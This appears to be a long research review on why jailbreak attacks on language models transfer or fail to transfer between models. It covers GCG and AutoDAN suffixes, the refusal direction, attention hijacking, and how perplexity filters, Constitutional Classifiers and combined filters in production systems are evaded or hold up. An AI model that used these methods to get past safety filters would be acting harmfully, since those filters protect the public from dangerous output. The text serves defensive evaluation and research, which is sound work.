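Knowing the parent helped for six of the eight families, sometimes a great deal. The exceptions were DeepSeek-7B, where the difference was tiny, and Llama-2-7B, where suffixes from the group did much better. When Tan and colleagues compared single source models with one another, suffixes from a model's own parent consistently transferred better than suffixes from unrelated parents.

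For the descendants of Qwen2.5-7B, using the parent raised the success rate from 2.8% to 30.0%, which suggests that they inherited some of its weaknesses. But this was only about half the 59.0% that GCG achieved on the targets themselves, so fine-tuning had changed the models enough to stop many of the suffixes. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, further training similarly weakened image attacks.

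Because both kinds of suffix attacked the same targets, the table also gives an access gap for GCG, which averages 28 points. A better attack can remove much of this gap. Tan and colleagues developed one that looks for patterns in the parent's internal vectors typical of jailbreaks that also work on descendants. It averaged 75.9% on the descendants without any access to them. For four of the eight families, it did better than both GCG and AutoDAN run directly on the targets. As with other negative access gaps, this means the direct attacks were far from the best possible.

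The patterns in the parent's vectors suggest that a model's internals can help predict which of its weaknesses will survive fine-tuning. For Llama-2-7B, a simple classifier predicted whether a jailbreak would also work on a descendant left out of the classifier's training, with an accuracy of around 75% or more in the deeper layers. But only 24.4% of GCG attacks computed on Llama-2-7B worked on its descendants, so always predicting failure would have been right about 76% of the time if the classifier's test cases had a similar mix. The new attack's success is better evidence than the classifier's accuracy, although the attack also searches for suffixes differently from GCG.

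None of these fine-tuning datasets was meant to make the models safer. Fine-tuning with that aim can have a very different effect, even when it involves training few weights. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This training draws attackers' suffix searches towards rare tokens that either lead to a harmless answer or make the attack easy to recognise. Across three open models and five attacks, the defence reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 53% to 8.3%, and only 1% of attacks produced a harmful answer without being recognisable.

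Most of the attacks were searches on the defended models, so these figures don't show how well suffixes from the original models would have transferred. But they are relevant to the objection about refusal training, because Snare drastically changed the results of attacks with little loss of general ability. This suggests that a score based on harmless prompts could miss the change. What a company fine-tunes a model to do may therefore matter more for shared weaknesses than how many weights it changes.

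### Small and large models from one family

Attackers can often run a small model from a family but not the largest one. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested whether the small model is a useful guide to the largest. Their method tries 70 known jailbreaks on practice requests, rather than computing new inputs, and gradually learns to favour the ones that work. They then used the preferences learned on one model to choose jailbreaks for another.

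Preferences learned on Gemma-3 12B succeeded on 87% of requests to Gemma-3 27B, only two points below preferences learned on the 27B model itself. Even those learned on the 4B model succeeded on 82%.

This is weaker evidence that models in the same family share weaknesses than it first appears, because preferences learned on Llama-3.3-70B, from a different company, reached 88% on the same Gemma model. The simplest explanation is that a few known jailbreaks work on many open models. One of them succeeded 73% of the time on average across the 15 models in the study, although 44% of the requests succeeded without any jailbreak.

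OpenAI's open models were an exception. On gpt-oss-20B, the same widely effective jailbreak succeeded only 6% of the time, while preferences learned on that model succeeded 49% of the time, so its weaknesses were not the usual ones. Shukla and colleagues also tried preferences learned on Llama-3.1-8B against the commercial model Grok and succeeded about 21% of the time, though the rate varied considerably with Grok's settings and even the time of day.

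Suffixes computed on one model can fail even on a close relative, as they did between the two Llama-2 chat models that Meade and colleagues tested. Transfer depends on the strength of the suffix as well as the similarity of the models, and those suffixes were often weak even on their source model. Closely related models can also differ in robustness. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, is more robust than GPT-5.6 Terra.

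### Open models trained on commercial models' answers

Developers sometimes train open models on answers from commercial chatbots, as Vicuna's developers did with ChatGPT. If similarity causes transfer, attacks built on such models should transfer better to the chatbots they learned from. A company also couldn't fully prevent this by refusing harmful requests, because harmless answers were enough in the distillation experiment.

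Papernot and colleagues tested commercial image classifiers directly by training substitute models on the services' own labels, and attacks built on the substitutes usually transferred. Angell and colleagues came close to such a test for chatbots, but they imitated only open models with at most 27 billion weights. A direct test would train an open model on a commercial model's answers, then compare how well equally strong attacks built on the open model before and after training transfer to the commercial one. It would also need a copy of the open model trained on another company's answers, to separate the effect of imitation from that of fine-tuning in general.

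Attacks developed on such copies may transfer less than the distillation results suggest. Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat reproduced the original's refusals but not its robustness to GCG, and there is no reason to expect an attack that exploits a weakness found only in the copy to work on the original.

The same case shows why outsiders can't judge similarity from a chatbot's answers alone. The similarity score requires each model's internal vectors, which commercial providers don't release, so an outsider can't calculate it for Claude, GPT or Gemini. A provider could calculate it for its own model and any open one, but the provider would still be extrapolating from text-only models with at most 70 billion weights.

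## Which attacks carry over to other models, and which do not?

Two attacks computed on the same source model can have very different success rates on the same target, so similarity between the models can't fully explain transfer. Attacks seem to transfer best when they weaken refusal and worst when they rely on details specific to the source model, though most of the evidence comes from small open models. Readable attacks transfer better than gibberish on only some targets, although they are commonly believed to transfer better in general.

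### Needless demands in the search

GCG searches for a suffix that makes a model likely to begin its answer with a particular opening. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that this imposes two unnecessary constraints on the attack. The model has to open with exact words chosen in advance, although it could give the same harmful answer after a different opening. The search also counts every token of that opening, including the last few, where models differ in minor formatting. For example, Llama 3 tends to put a heading in bold, while Llama 2 does not. A suffix that satisfies both constraints may therefore be fitted to tendencies that other models don't share.

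Yang and colleagues computed attacks on Llama-3-8B with 20 HarmBench requests, tested them on the full set of 200, and dropped each demand separately. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Demands kept | Source (Llama-3-8B) | Average of seven targets | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 31.5% | 18.4% | 5.8% |
| Fixed wording only | 25.8% | 14.1% | 1.3% |
| Fixed final tokens only | 51.0% | 44.8% | 10.7% |
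| Neither | 85.2% | 50.3% | 13.5% |

Most of the gain came from the step that dropped the fixed wording, but that step also added an instruction about the answer to each request. The comparison has no test of that instruction without the computed text. On one model, new wording alone produced nearly all of UltraBreak's success, so the instruction could account for much of the improvement on easy targets.

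It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from reduced overfitting. Success rose on the source model too, and the gap between source and targets grew from 13 to 35 percentage points. Average success on the targets was 58% of the source rate before the change and 59% after, which looks more like a stronger attack on every model than reduced overfitting. With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source, that ratio rose from 40% to 64%, which fits reduced overfitting better.

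Another test supports that account more directly. As Yang and colleagues counted more of the opening's tokens, the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 21% to 2.5%, while the rate on the source model fell only from 85.2% to 71.8%. The table shows a larger drop on the source model, to 51.0%, but those runs varied a lot. The rate on Qwen2-7B, an easier target, stayed near 87%. So the final tokens mattered most on a target with strong safety training.

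The improvement on GPT-4 was small. The improved attack's success rate was 13.5%, which is between HarmBench's rates for plain requests (7.0%) and ordinary transferred suffixes (21.0%) on the same version. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that well-defended models remain hard to attack this way.

*Don't Say No* (2024), which introduced the DSN attack, identifies a different flaw in the same objective. The first token largely decides whether a model complies, but the loss weights every token equally. Suppose the target opening has ten tokens. With suffix A, the model gives the first token a probability of 1% and each of the others 99%. With suffix B, it gives the first token 90% and each of the others 50%. The average loss per token is 0.47 for A and 0.63 for B, so the search keeps A, even though the model would almost never begin that way and would probably refuse.

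The clearest sign of overfitting is an attack that improves on its source model while getting worse on others, as GCG's gibberish suffixes sometimes do late in a long search. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found the same pattern in readable, multi-turn attacks. Penalising the attacker for refusals during training raised its average success on Qwen2.5-7B, the model it trained against, from 87.8% to 90.8%, but lowered its success on other models.

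### The suffix loses its influence

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, studied which parts of an input influence a model most. They had the model complete a short sentence about the intent of a request. They removed parts of the input one at a time, recorded how much the model's scores for the next word changed, and scaled the changes to add up to 100%. They call each part's share of the total change its perceived importance.

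In the paper's main example, a 19-token GCG suffix computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat. The example uses a single five-word request, and two of those words reveal its harmful purpose.

| Part of the input | Source, no suffix | Source, with suffix | Target, no suffix | Target, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two harmful words | 58% | 15% | 58% | 26% |
| Three neutral words | 42% | 22% | 42% | 39% |
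| Suffix | – | 63% | – | 35% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the suffix distracts the source model from the harmful words, and that the target model regains its focus on them. The first claim fits the numbers well. The second fits less well, because on the target each harmful word had about the same importance as each neutral one, roughly 13%. The suffix lost influence and all the other words gained some, without a particular shift back to the harmful ones.

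The suffix's influence was fragile even on the source model, where swapping its two halves cut its importance from 63% to 40%. Order also mattered in older attacks on models without safety training. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) shuffled a four-word trigger that made a small model produce offensive text, and only 6 of the 24 possible orders still worked.

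Lin and colleagues also compared importance on the source and target models across AdvBench, which gives broader evidence than a single request. They included PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewords a request in ordinary prose. The total change in importance from source to target was 28% smaller for PAIR than for GCG, and 86% smaller for their own attack, which spreads importance evenly over the request instead of adding a suffix.

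If stable importance causes transfer, that last attack should transfer well. It got past GPT-4's refusals 97.7% of the time when measured by a check for refusal phrases, and 63.6% of the time when GPT-4 also judged whether the answers were harmful. But the attack changes words in the request and uses feedback from repeated queries to the target, so its success is weak evidence about why fixed suffixes fail to transfer.

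### The refusal direction

A third explanation concerns what a suffix does inside the model. While processing text, a model computes a vector of activations for each token at each layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these vectors over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

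The result, r, is the refusal direction. An activation that points strongly along it usually precedes a refusal. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, removing the component along r from the activations made the models answer harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. The direction therefore causally affects refusal.

The measurement is stable. *AnchorRep* recomputed the direction on Llama-3-8B, changing the prompts and wordings one at a time, and each new direction had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original. But one direction doesn't capture everything about refusal. In *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), removing one direction from Llama-3-8B led to harmful answers 15.1% of the time, while removing several raised this to 88.1%. Arditi and colleagues also caution that r might represent harm or danger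 instead of refusal, and that their findings might not hold for commercial models.

Different models seem to contain similar directions once a researcher translates between their activations. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mapped one model's refusal direction into a second model and removed it there. Across three pairs of models, this weakened refusal much as removing the second model's own direction did. For one pair with very different designs, Mamba and Mistral, attacks succeeded 60% of the time after this removal, compared with 27% after removing a random direction.

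A text attack doesn't need a mapping between models' activations, because each model computes its own activations from the same words. If a suffix lowers refusal activity in several models, it should work on all of them.

### Which internal changes predict success?

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested this idea statistically. They computed 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models, or 10,000 suffixes per model. Three measurements then served as predictors of whether a suffix would work on a request other than its own:

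- Refusal connectivity is how far the plain request's activation points along the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces that amount.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with refusal along the first, and a suffix changes a request's activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5). The refusal connectivity is 5, the push is 5 − 2 = 3, and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 1 = 4.

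The table gives the effect of each measurement when the analysis includes all three. The units are log-odds per standard deviation, so an effect of b multiplies the odds of success by e^b. Asterisks mark effects that were not statistically significant.

| Where the suffixes were tried | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
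| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18* | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| From Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-3B | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| From Qwen2.5-3B to Llama-3.2-1B | −1.64* | −0.99* | 1.59* |

The first four rows cover transfer between requests on one model, where the push strongly predicts success. On Llama 2, increasing the push by one standard deviation would raise a 1% chance of success to about 27%. Only the last two rows cover transfer between models. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the same increase would raise a 1% chance to about 3.7%. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, so few suffixes worked that no effect was significant. How similar two requests were in meaning had only a small effect on whether a suffix carried over between them.

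These are correlations, and a model that is about to comply might show little refusal activity whatever the cause. Ball and colleagues therefore changed the GCG search on Llama 3.2. Favouring suffixes with a larger push raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and favouring a larger orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, each at the best of six settings. The strongest settings did worse than the unmodified search. The results support a causal role for both the push and the shift, but the gains are small, and the experiment didn't test transfer to another model.

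In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on commercial models. They computed the attacks on Llama-3 using GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts from hand-written jailbreaks. They ran each method with and without a term that penalises activity along Llama-3's refusal direction. The table shows how often the best single attack text succeeded on 50 AdvBench requests.

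| Target | GCG | GCG with refusal term | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with refusal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 22% | 60% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% |

Success rose in all eight comparisons. On GPT-4o, each attack succeeded on ten more of the 50 requests. These figures are for the best attack text, and fewer than a tenth of ordinary suffixes transferred well in the same study. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the attacks lowered refusal activity inside GPT-4o as they did inside Llama-3. But aiming the attacks at an internal feature of an open model made them work better on a commercial one, as we would expect if the refusal explanation is right.

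An attack that suppresses refusal on its source model may not transfer, even to other models in the same family. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) computed one suffix to steer Gemma-2-2B away from refusal on 22 requests. The suffix worked on ten requests with that model, two with the older Gemma-1.1-2B, and none with the larger Gemma-2-9B. A suffix computed on Qwen3-1.7B transferred better. It worked on ten requests with that model and seven with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only two with Qwen3-4B.

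### Do the explanations compete?

Distraction and refusal suppression may be two stages of one process. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix cut Qwen 1.8B's activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The suffix also changed the model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws information from earlier tokens. In the eight components that contributed most to the refusal direction, attention shifted from the request towards the suffix. If those components no longer process the harmful words, they are less likely to signal refusal.

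That analysis covered one suffix on one small model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined 350 GCG suffixes and found that suffixes that worked on more requests took over attention more strongly. The pattern held even among attempts the model refused, so it isn't just a side effect of success. But the finding is about generality across requests, and a suffix that works on many requests to one model could still fail on every other model.

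Overfitting is compatible with both accounts, because it can explain why an effect disappears on another model, whatever the effect is. A suffix could suppress refusal on its source model through a quirk that no other model has, as may have happened with the Gemma suffix.

The main alternative to the overfitting explanation is simpler: GCG is a weak search. If overfitting is the problem, some changes should help on the source model and hurt on the target, whereas improvements to a weak search should help on both. *Not All Turns Matter* fits the first prediction. Yang and colleagues' results with Llama-3 mostly fit the second, as do those of Huang and colleagues, whose refusal term raised success on Llama-3 itself from 2% to more than 50%. Both problems probably exist, and a suffix that barely works on its source model can't show much about overfitting.

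Yang and colleagues blame the fixed opening, but Huang and colleagues got most of their gain on Llama-3 while keeping a standard one. With the refusal term, their attack on Llama-3 succeeded about 50% of the time using the standard opening and 58% using one the model would produce naturally. Dropping the fixed wording may help, but it isn't the only way to strengthen an attack.

For all three explanations, the tests on commercial models measured only whether a modified attack succeeded more often. All the internal measurements come from open models. The newest commercial targets in these tests date from early 2025, so no one has shown that the same changes would help against current models.

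### Readable and unreadable attacks

Yang and colleagues write that hand-written and reworded jailbreaks generally transfer better than gradient-based ones, and Lin and colleagues attribute PAIR's better transfer to the readability of its prompts. A plausible reason is that every chatbot has learned to follow ordinary language, while a gibberish suffix may depend on how one model processes unusual tokens. The high success rates on recent commercial models also come mostly from readable attacks.

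Huang and colleagues' results support the claim for GPT-4o, where AutoDAN succeeded 56% of the time and GCG 2%. But AutoDAN starts from a hand-written jailbreak, which may account for much of its success, so the two attacks differ in more than readability. Which attack transfers better also depends on the target. On Mistral-7B v0.1, an open model, GCG suffixes from the same source succeeded 44% of the time and AutoDAN prompts 4%.

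PAIR's advantage is just as uneven. On AdvBench, Lin and colleagues found that it avoided refusal 85.6% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 27.2% for GCG, but GCG did better on Vicuna (92.3% to 79.6%). On OpenAI's o1-preview, PAIR did better on AdvBench (72.1% to 43.3%) but worse on another set of requests (54% to 72%). These figures count every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, o1-preview's answers on AdvBench averaged only 1.8 for PAIR and 1.5 for GCG, so many of the counted successes were probably harmless.

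Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, report that GCG attacks transferred better than AutoDAN attacks, the opposite of the usual claim. They computed attacks on three larger open models, including Llama-3-70B, and tried them on six small ones with between 125 million and one billion weights. The transfer rate reached 88% for GCG, while AutoDAN peaked at 53% and mostly stayed below 20%. The researchers suggest that AutoDAN's evolutionary search fits its prompts more closely to the source model.

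This is a counterexample to a general rule, but it doesn't reveal much about attacks on commercial chatbots. The highest GCG rates were on the smallest models, such as OPT-125M, which its developers never trained to refuse. GCG leaves the harmful request readable, so a model that doesn't refuse might give an unsafe answer even without the suffix. The comparison doesn't include harmful requests without a suffix, which would test this. The formula also counts a prompt only if it works on both the large model and the small one, so AutoDAN's low rates may partly reflect failures on the large models.

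Changing the search objective can matter more than making prompts readable. With the refusal term, GCG's gibberish prompts succeeded more often than ordinary AutoDAN's readable ones on GPT-3.5 Turbo (86% vs. 72%) and GPT-4 (30% vs. 14%). On GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, AutoDAN's prompts stayed well ahead, and adding the refusal term to AutoDAN widened the lead.

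## What else does an attack meet in a production system?

A transferred attack on a commercial chatbot usually has to get past filters, hidden instructions and account monitoring as well as the model's own safety training. Any of these can stop an attack that would have worked on the model alone. In one test, a single filter that takes little compute cut the success rate of a computed suffix on GPT-3.5 from 94% to 2%, although the model itself was as vulnerable as before. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model is well aligned.

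### From the account to the answer

Suppose an attacker computes a suffix on an open model, appends it to a harmful request, and sends both to a commercial chatbot. Services differ, but a heavily defended one might handle the input as follows.

The first check is on the sender. Providers can suspend accounts that repeatedly break the rules or, as Luo and Han note, apply stricter filters to them. Transfer helps attackers avoid this check, because they do the long search on another model and send the provider only the finished input. Testers are more likely to trigger it, because they send the same suffix with hundreds of requests. If the provider tightens the filters on their account halfway through, later requests may fail for a reason unrelated to the suffix.

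An input filter then checks the message and can block it before it reaches the model. Some filters check for harmful topics, and others for signs of a jailbreak or for improbable text.

If the message passes, the service places it in a longer text, after hidden instructions (the system prompt) and special markers that separate them from the user's words. On an open model, an attacker can rewrite all of this and also supply the start of the reply. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the user of a chat service can do neither. A suffix that relied on the source model's format may stop working when the service's text surrounds it.

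The model's own training matters only at this point. If the model complies, an output filter checks the content of the answer and may cut it off partway, so how odd the input looked makes little difference. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), an output filter blocked 52% to 56% of the attacks using each of three kinds of suffix.

An attack that gets through may not work for long, because the provider can suspend the account, update the filters or retrain the model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a red-teamer from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes finding attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and working with both companies to fix them.

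### Filters for improbable text

Gibberish suffixes are easy to recognise because ordinary text almost never contains such sequences of tokens. A perplexity filter measures this using the probability that a language model gives to each token. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

A perplexity filter rejects any message whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. If every token in a message has a probability of 1/30, its perplexity is 30. *Logit-Gap Steering* reports a perplexity of 18,204 for a typical GCG suffix.

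In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), such a filter caught every GCG prompt and let every plain AdvBench request through. Google warns in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that code, web addresses and mathematics in real messages can set off false alarms. A provider therefore has to raise the threshold to allow more improbable text, and some attacks then pass. When Nurlanov and colleagues chose a threshold that rejected 5% of real user prompts, GCG still succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama 2 and RAILS on 38%. Without a filter, the success rates in their main results were 43.9% and 90.2%.

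Perplexity filters also miss readable attacks, and they can miss gibberish inside a long readable text. For example, adding a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000 to a 20-token request with a perplexity of 30 raises the perplexity of the whole message to about 550. Adding the same suffix to 400 tokens of text with a perplexity of 30 raises it to only about 40.

This probably explains why results differed between two studies of the Adaptive attack, which puts a computed suffix in a long hand-written template. Luo and Han's filter averaged over the whole prompt, and the attack still succeeded on 100% of requests to GPT-3.5. Boreiko and colleagues' filter checked eight tokens at a time, using counts of how often pairs of tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text. It passed 99.9% of normal text and stopped both the Adaptive attack and GCG, but the two attacks regained most of their success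 after the researchers adapted them to the filter.

### Combining defences

Luo and Han first measured how much 15 defences lowered the quality of ordinary answers. They then tested the 11 that lowered it least, alone and in combination, against five attacks that had worked well on undefended models. Two of the five, DSN and Adaptive, use computed suffixes. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each succeeded against GPT-3.5 within 15 tries.

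| Defence | DSN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 100 |
| Perplexity filter | 2 | 100 |
| Prompt Guard 2, an input filter for jailbreaks | 71 | 0 |
| Both input filters | 1 | 0 |
| Self-reminder | 3 | 96 |
| Llama Guard 3 on the output | 17 | 4 |

Each of the two input filters stops the attack that the other misses. The self-reminder instead wraps the request in an instruction to answer responsibly. This alone nearly eliminated DSN's success on GPT-3.5, but the attack still succeeded 59% of the time on Vicuna. Two other defences added computed text after the user's message and lowered DSN's success on GPT-3.5 only to 74% and 82%. Moving the suffix away from the end of the prompt was therefore not enough, and the content of the reminder probably mattered.

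Luo and Han recommend three combinations, which cut attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 by 86.7%, 94.6% and 97.4%, averaged over the five attacks. They then tried the same combinations on two newer models with 200 new requests. Each cell in the table gives the figure for GPT-5.4-mini first, then the one for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Combination | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Harmless prompts rejected |
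|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters | 90.4%, 84.8% | −6.3%, −10.1% | 1.2%, 1.2% |
| Two input and two output filters | 92.3%, 96.1% | −1.9%, −2.5% | 8.0%, 7.2% |
| Two input filters, self-reminder and three output filters | 100%, 96.3% | +1.4%, −0.5% | 7.6%, 8.0% |

A language model judged answer quality on ordinary instructions. The harmless prompts were designed to be close to the safety boundary, so false refusals would probably be rarer in everyday use. The pair of input filters rejected the fewest borderline prompts but lowered answer quality the most. In a test on a small model, the largest combination added about two seconds per answer, while the pair added no measurable delay.

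The average reduction hides large differences. On GPT-5.4-mini, the pair of input filters and the four filters have similar averages, 90.4% and 92.3%, but across all five attack methods, 44 attacks succeeded against the pair and only three against the four. Nearly all of the 44 came from ReNeLLM, which rewords the request in ordinary language. The measure averages percentage reductions, so cutting DSN from four successes to one counts as 75%, less than the 80% for cutting a common attack from 100 successes to 20.

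These results apply to attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defences, but they show that ordinary, publicly available filters can make a very vulnerable model look robust to transferred suffixes.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of filters built for a commercial service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed. The rules allow explaining school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model used the rules to write large numbers of harmful and harmless examples, including disguised and translated ones. Sharma and colleagues then trained two classifiers on these examples, one that checks the input and another that rescores the answer after every token and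 can stop it midway.

They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) looking for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One had seemed to, but only because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged the response.

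The prototype was also unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it blocked over 95% of jailbreaks, while the model alone blocked 14%. However, the thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on the version with the low refusal rate.

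In February 2025, Anthropic opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week. The company's web page on the project, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight of the test's questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because participants received automatic feedback on their answers and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

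*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) introduces the successor and describes two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a harmless document, or have the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the question beside them. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%.

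The new design uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. To save computing power, a very small classifier called a probe first screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. The system then decides whether to block based on a combined score from both.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if exploiting it produced answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

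| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the last version in 1,736 hours. It uses far less compute, but the evidence that it is also more robust is weak. Testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time if it were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage version, and about 12% of the time if it were as vulnerable as the first version. Such contests can also miss universal jailbreaks. No participant found one for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated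 tools.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate versions refused even less.

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input filter. The attack repeatedly set off the filters, which would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned, but the testers' accounts were exempt from bans. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added countermeasures.

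### Which stage stopped the attack?

An outsider who measures a success rate sees the combined effect of all the stages. Leaving out account checks, the rate is:

success = (1 − i) × m × (1 − o)

Here i is the share of attacks that the input filter blocks, m is the share of the remaining attacks that the model answers harmfully, and o is the share of those answers that the output filter blocks.

In a hypothetical service, the input filter blocks 90% of attack attempts, the model complies with 60% of those that get through, and the output filter blocks 80% of the resulting responses. The attack succeeds 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.2% of the time. A second service has no filters, but its model complies only 1.2% of the time, so an outside tester would measure the same success rate on both. If an attacker finds a wording that the input filter misses and the model responds as before, success on the first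 service rises to 12%. If someone steals the weights and runs the model without filters, it rises to 60%. On the second service, it stays at 1.2% in both cases.

Sharma and colleagues were able to separate the stages because they controlled all of them. They replayed a sample of their testers' prompts with different safeguards switched on:

- A model without safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time.
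- With safety training, the rate was 14%.
- Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%.
- Adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

The model's alignment accounted for only two of the 15.5 points, so the 0.5% on its own could make alignment look more effective than it was. Most of the prompts failed even without safeguards, probably because the testers had reworded the questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that they no longer asked for anything harmful.

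The order of the steps also affects the result. The output classifier seems to contribute only 1.5 points, but it came last, when few successful attacks were left to block. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by running each filter on all the inputs and all the outputs. One of the attacks it tested, CodeChameleon, which hides the request in a programming task, succeeded 38% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B without a filter. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5% of the attack's inputs and 24% of the outputs, while Llama Guard flagged 56% and 61%. The same attack on the same model could therefore look like a success or a failure depending on the provider's filter.

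Outsiders can rarely run such tests. Some services show when a filter has blocked a message, but not whether the model would have refused it too. The AI Security Institute's testers got past the models' own refusals with a basic hand-written jailbreak, and they say such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the filters. For these services, a low success rate is mainly evidence about the filters.

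A test of a production system is also evidence about that system on a particular date, because providers can change a model, filter or threshold without telling anyone. Safeguards have been improving quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for some types of request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40. Changes can also make an old attack work again. A provider has good reason to loosen a filter that blocks too many harmless requests, and a suffix that failed last month may then reach a model that was never robust to it.

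## Does a low transfer rate show that a system is safe?

A low transfer rate is only weak evidence that a system is safe. It shows that attacks computed on other models usually fail within the number of tries the tester allowed. It doesn't cover attackers who adjust an attack to the system, switch to a different kind of attack, or keep trying. Low transfer is still worth having because it removes the easiest attacks.

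A low transfer rate is good evidence that a system is robust only if the same attacks would probably have succeeded against a vulnerable system. The usual argument for safety is that attacks that broke other models fail on this one, but if they also fail on most vulnerable systems, their failure is weak evidence of robustness.

Buyers are likely to encounter this argument when they read public safety scores. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index meant to help people choose a model, and part of it measures whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A suffix computed on an open model is a similar test, because the attacker did not adjust it to the target.

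### Defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues put the argument to the test with twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these had originally reported attack success rates near zero, against either fixed attacks or generic searches that nobody had adapted to the defence. The new study drew on four families of attack:

- gradient search;
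- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write attacks that score well;
- evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps varying the most promising attempts;
- an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

For each of the twelve defences, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

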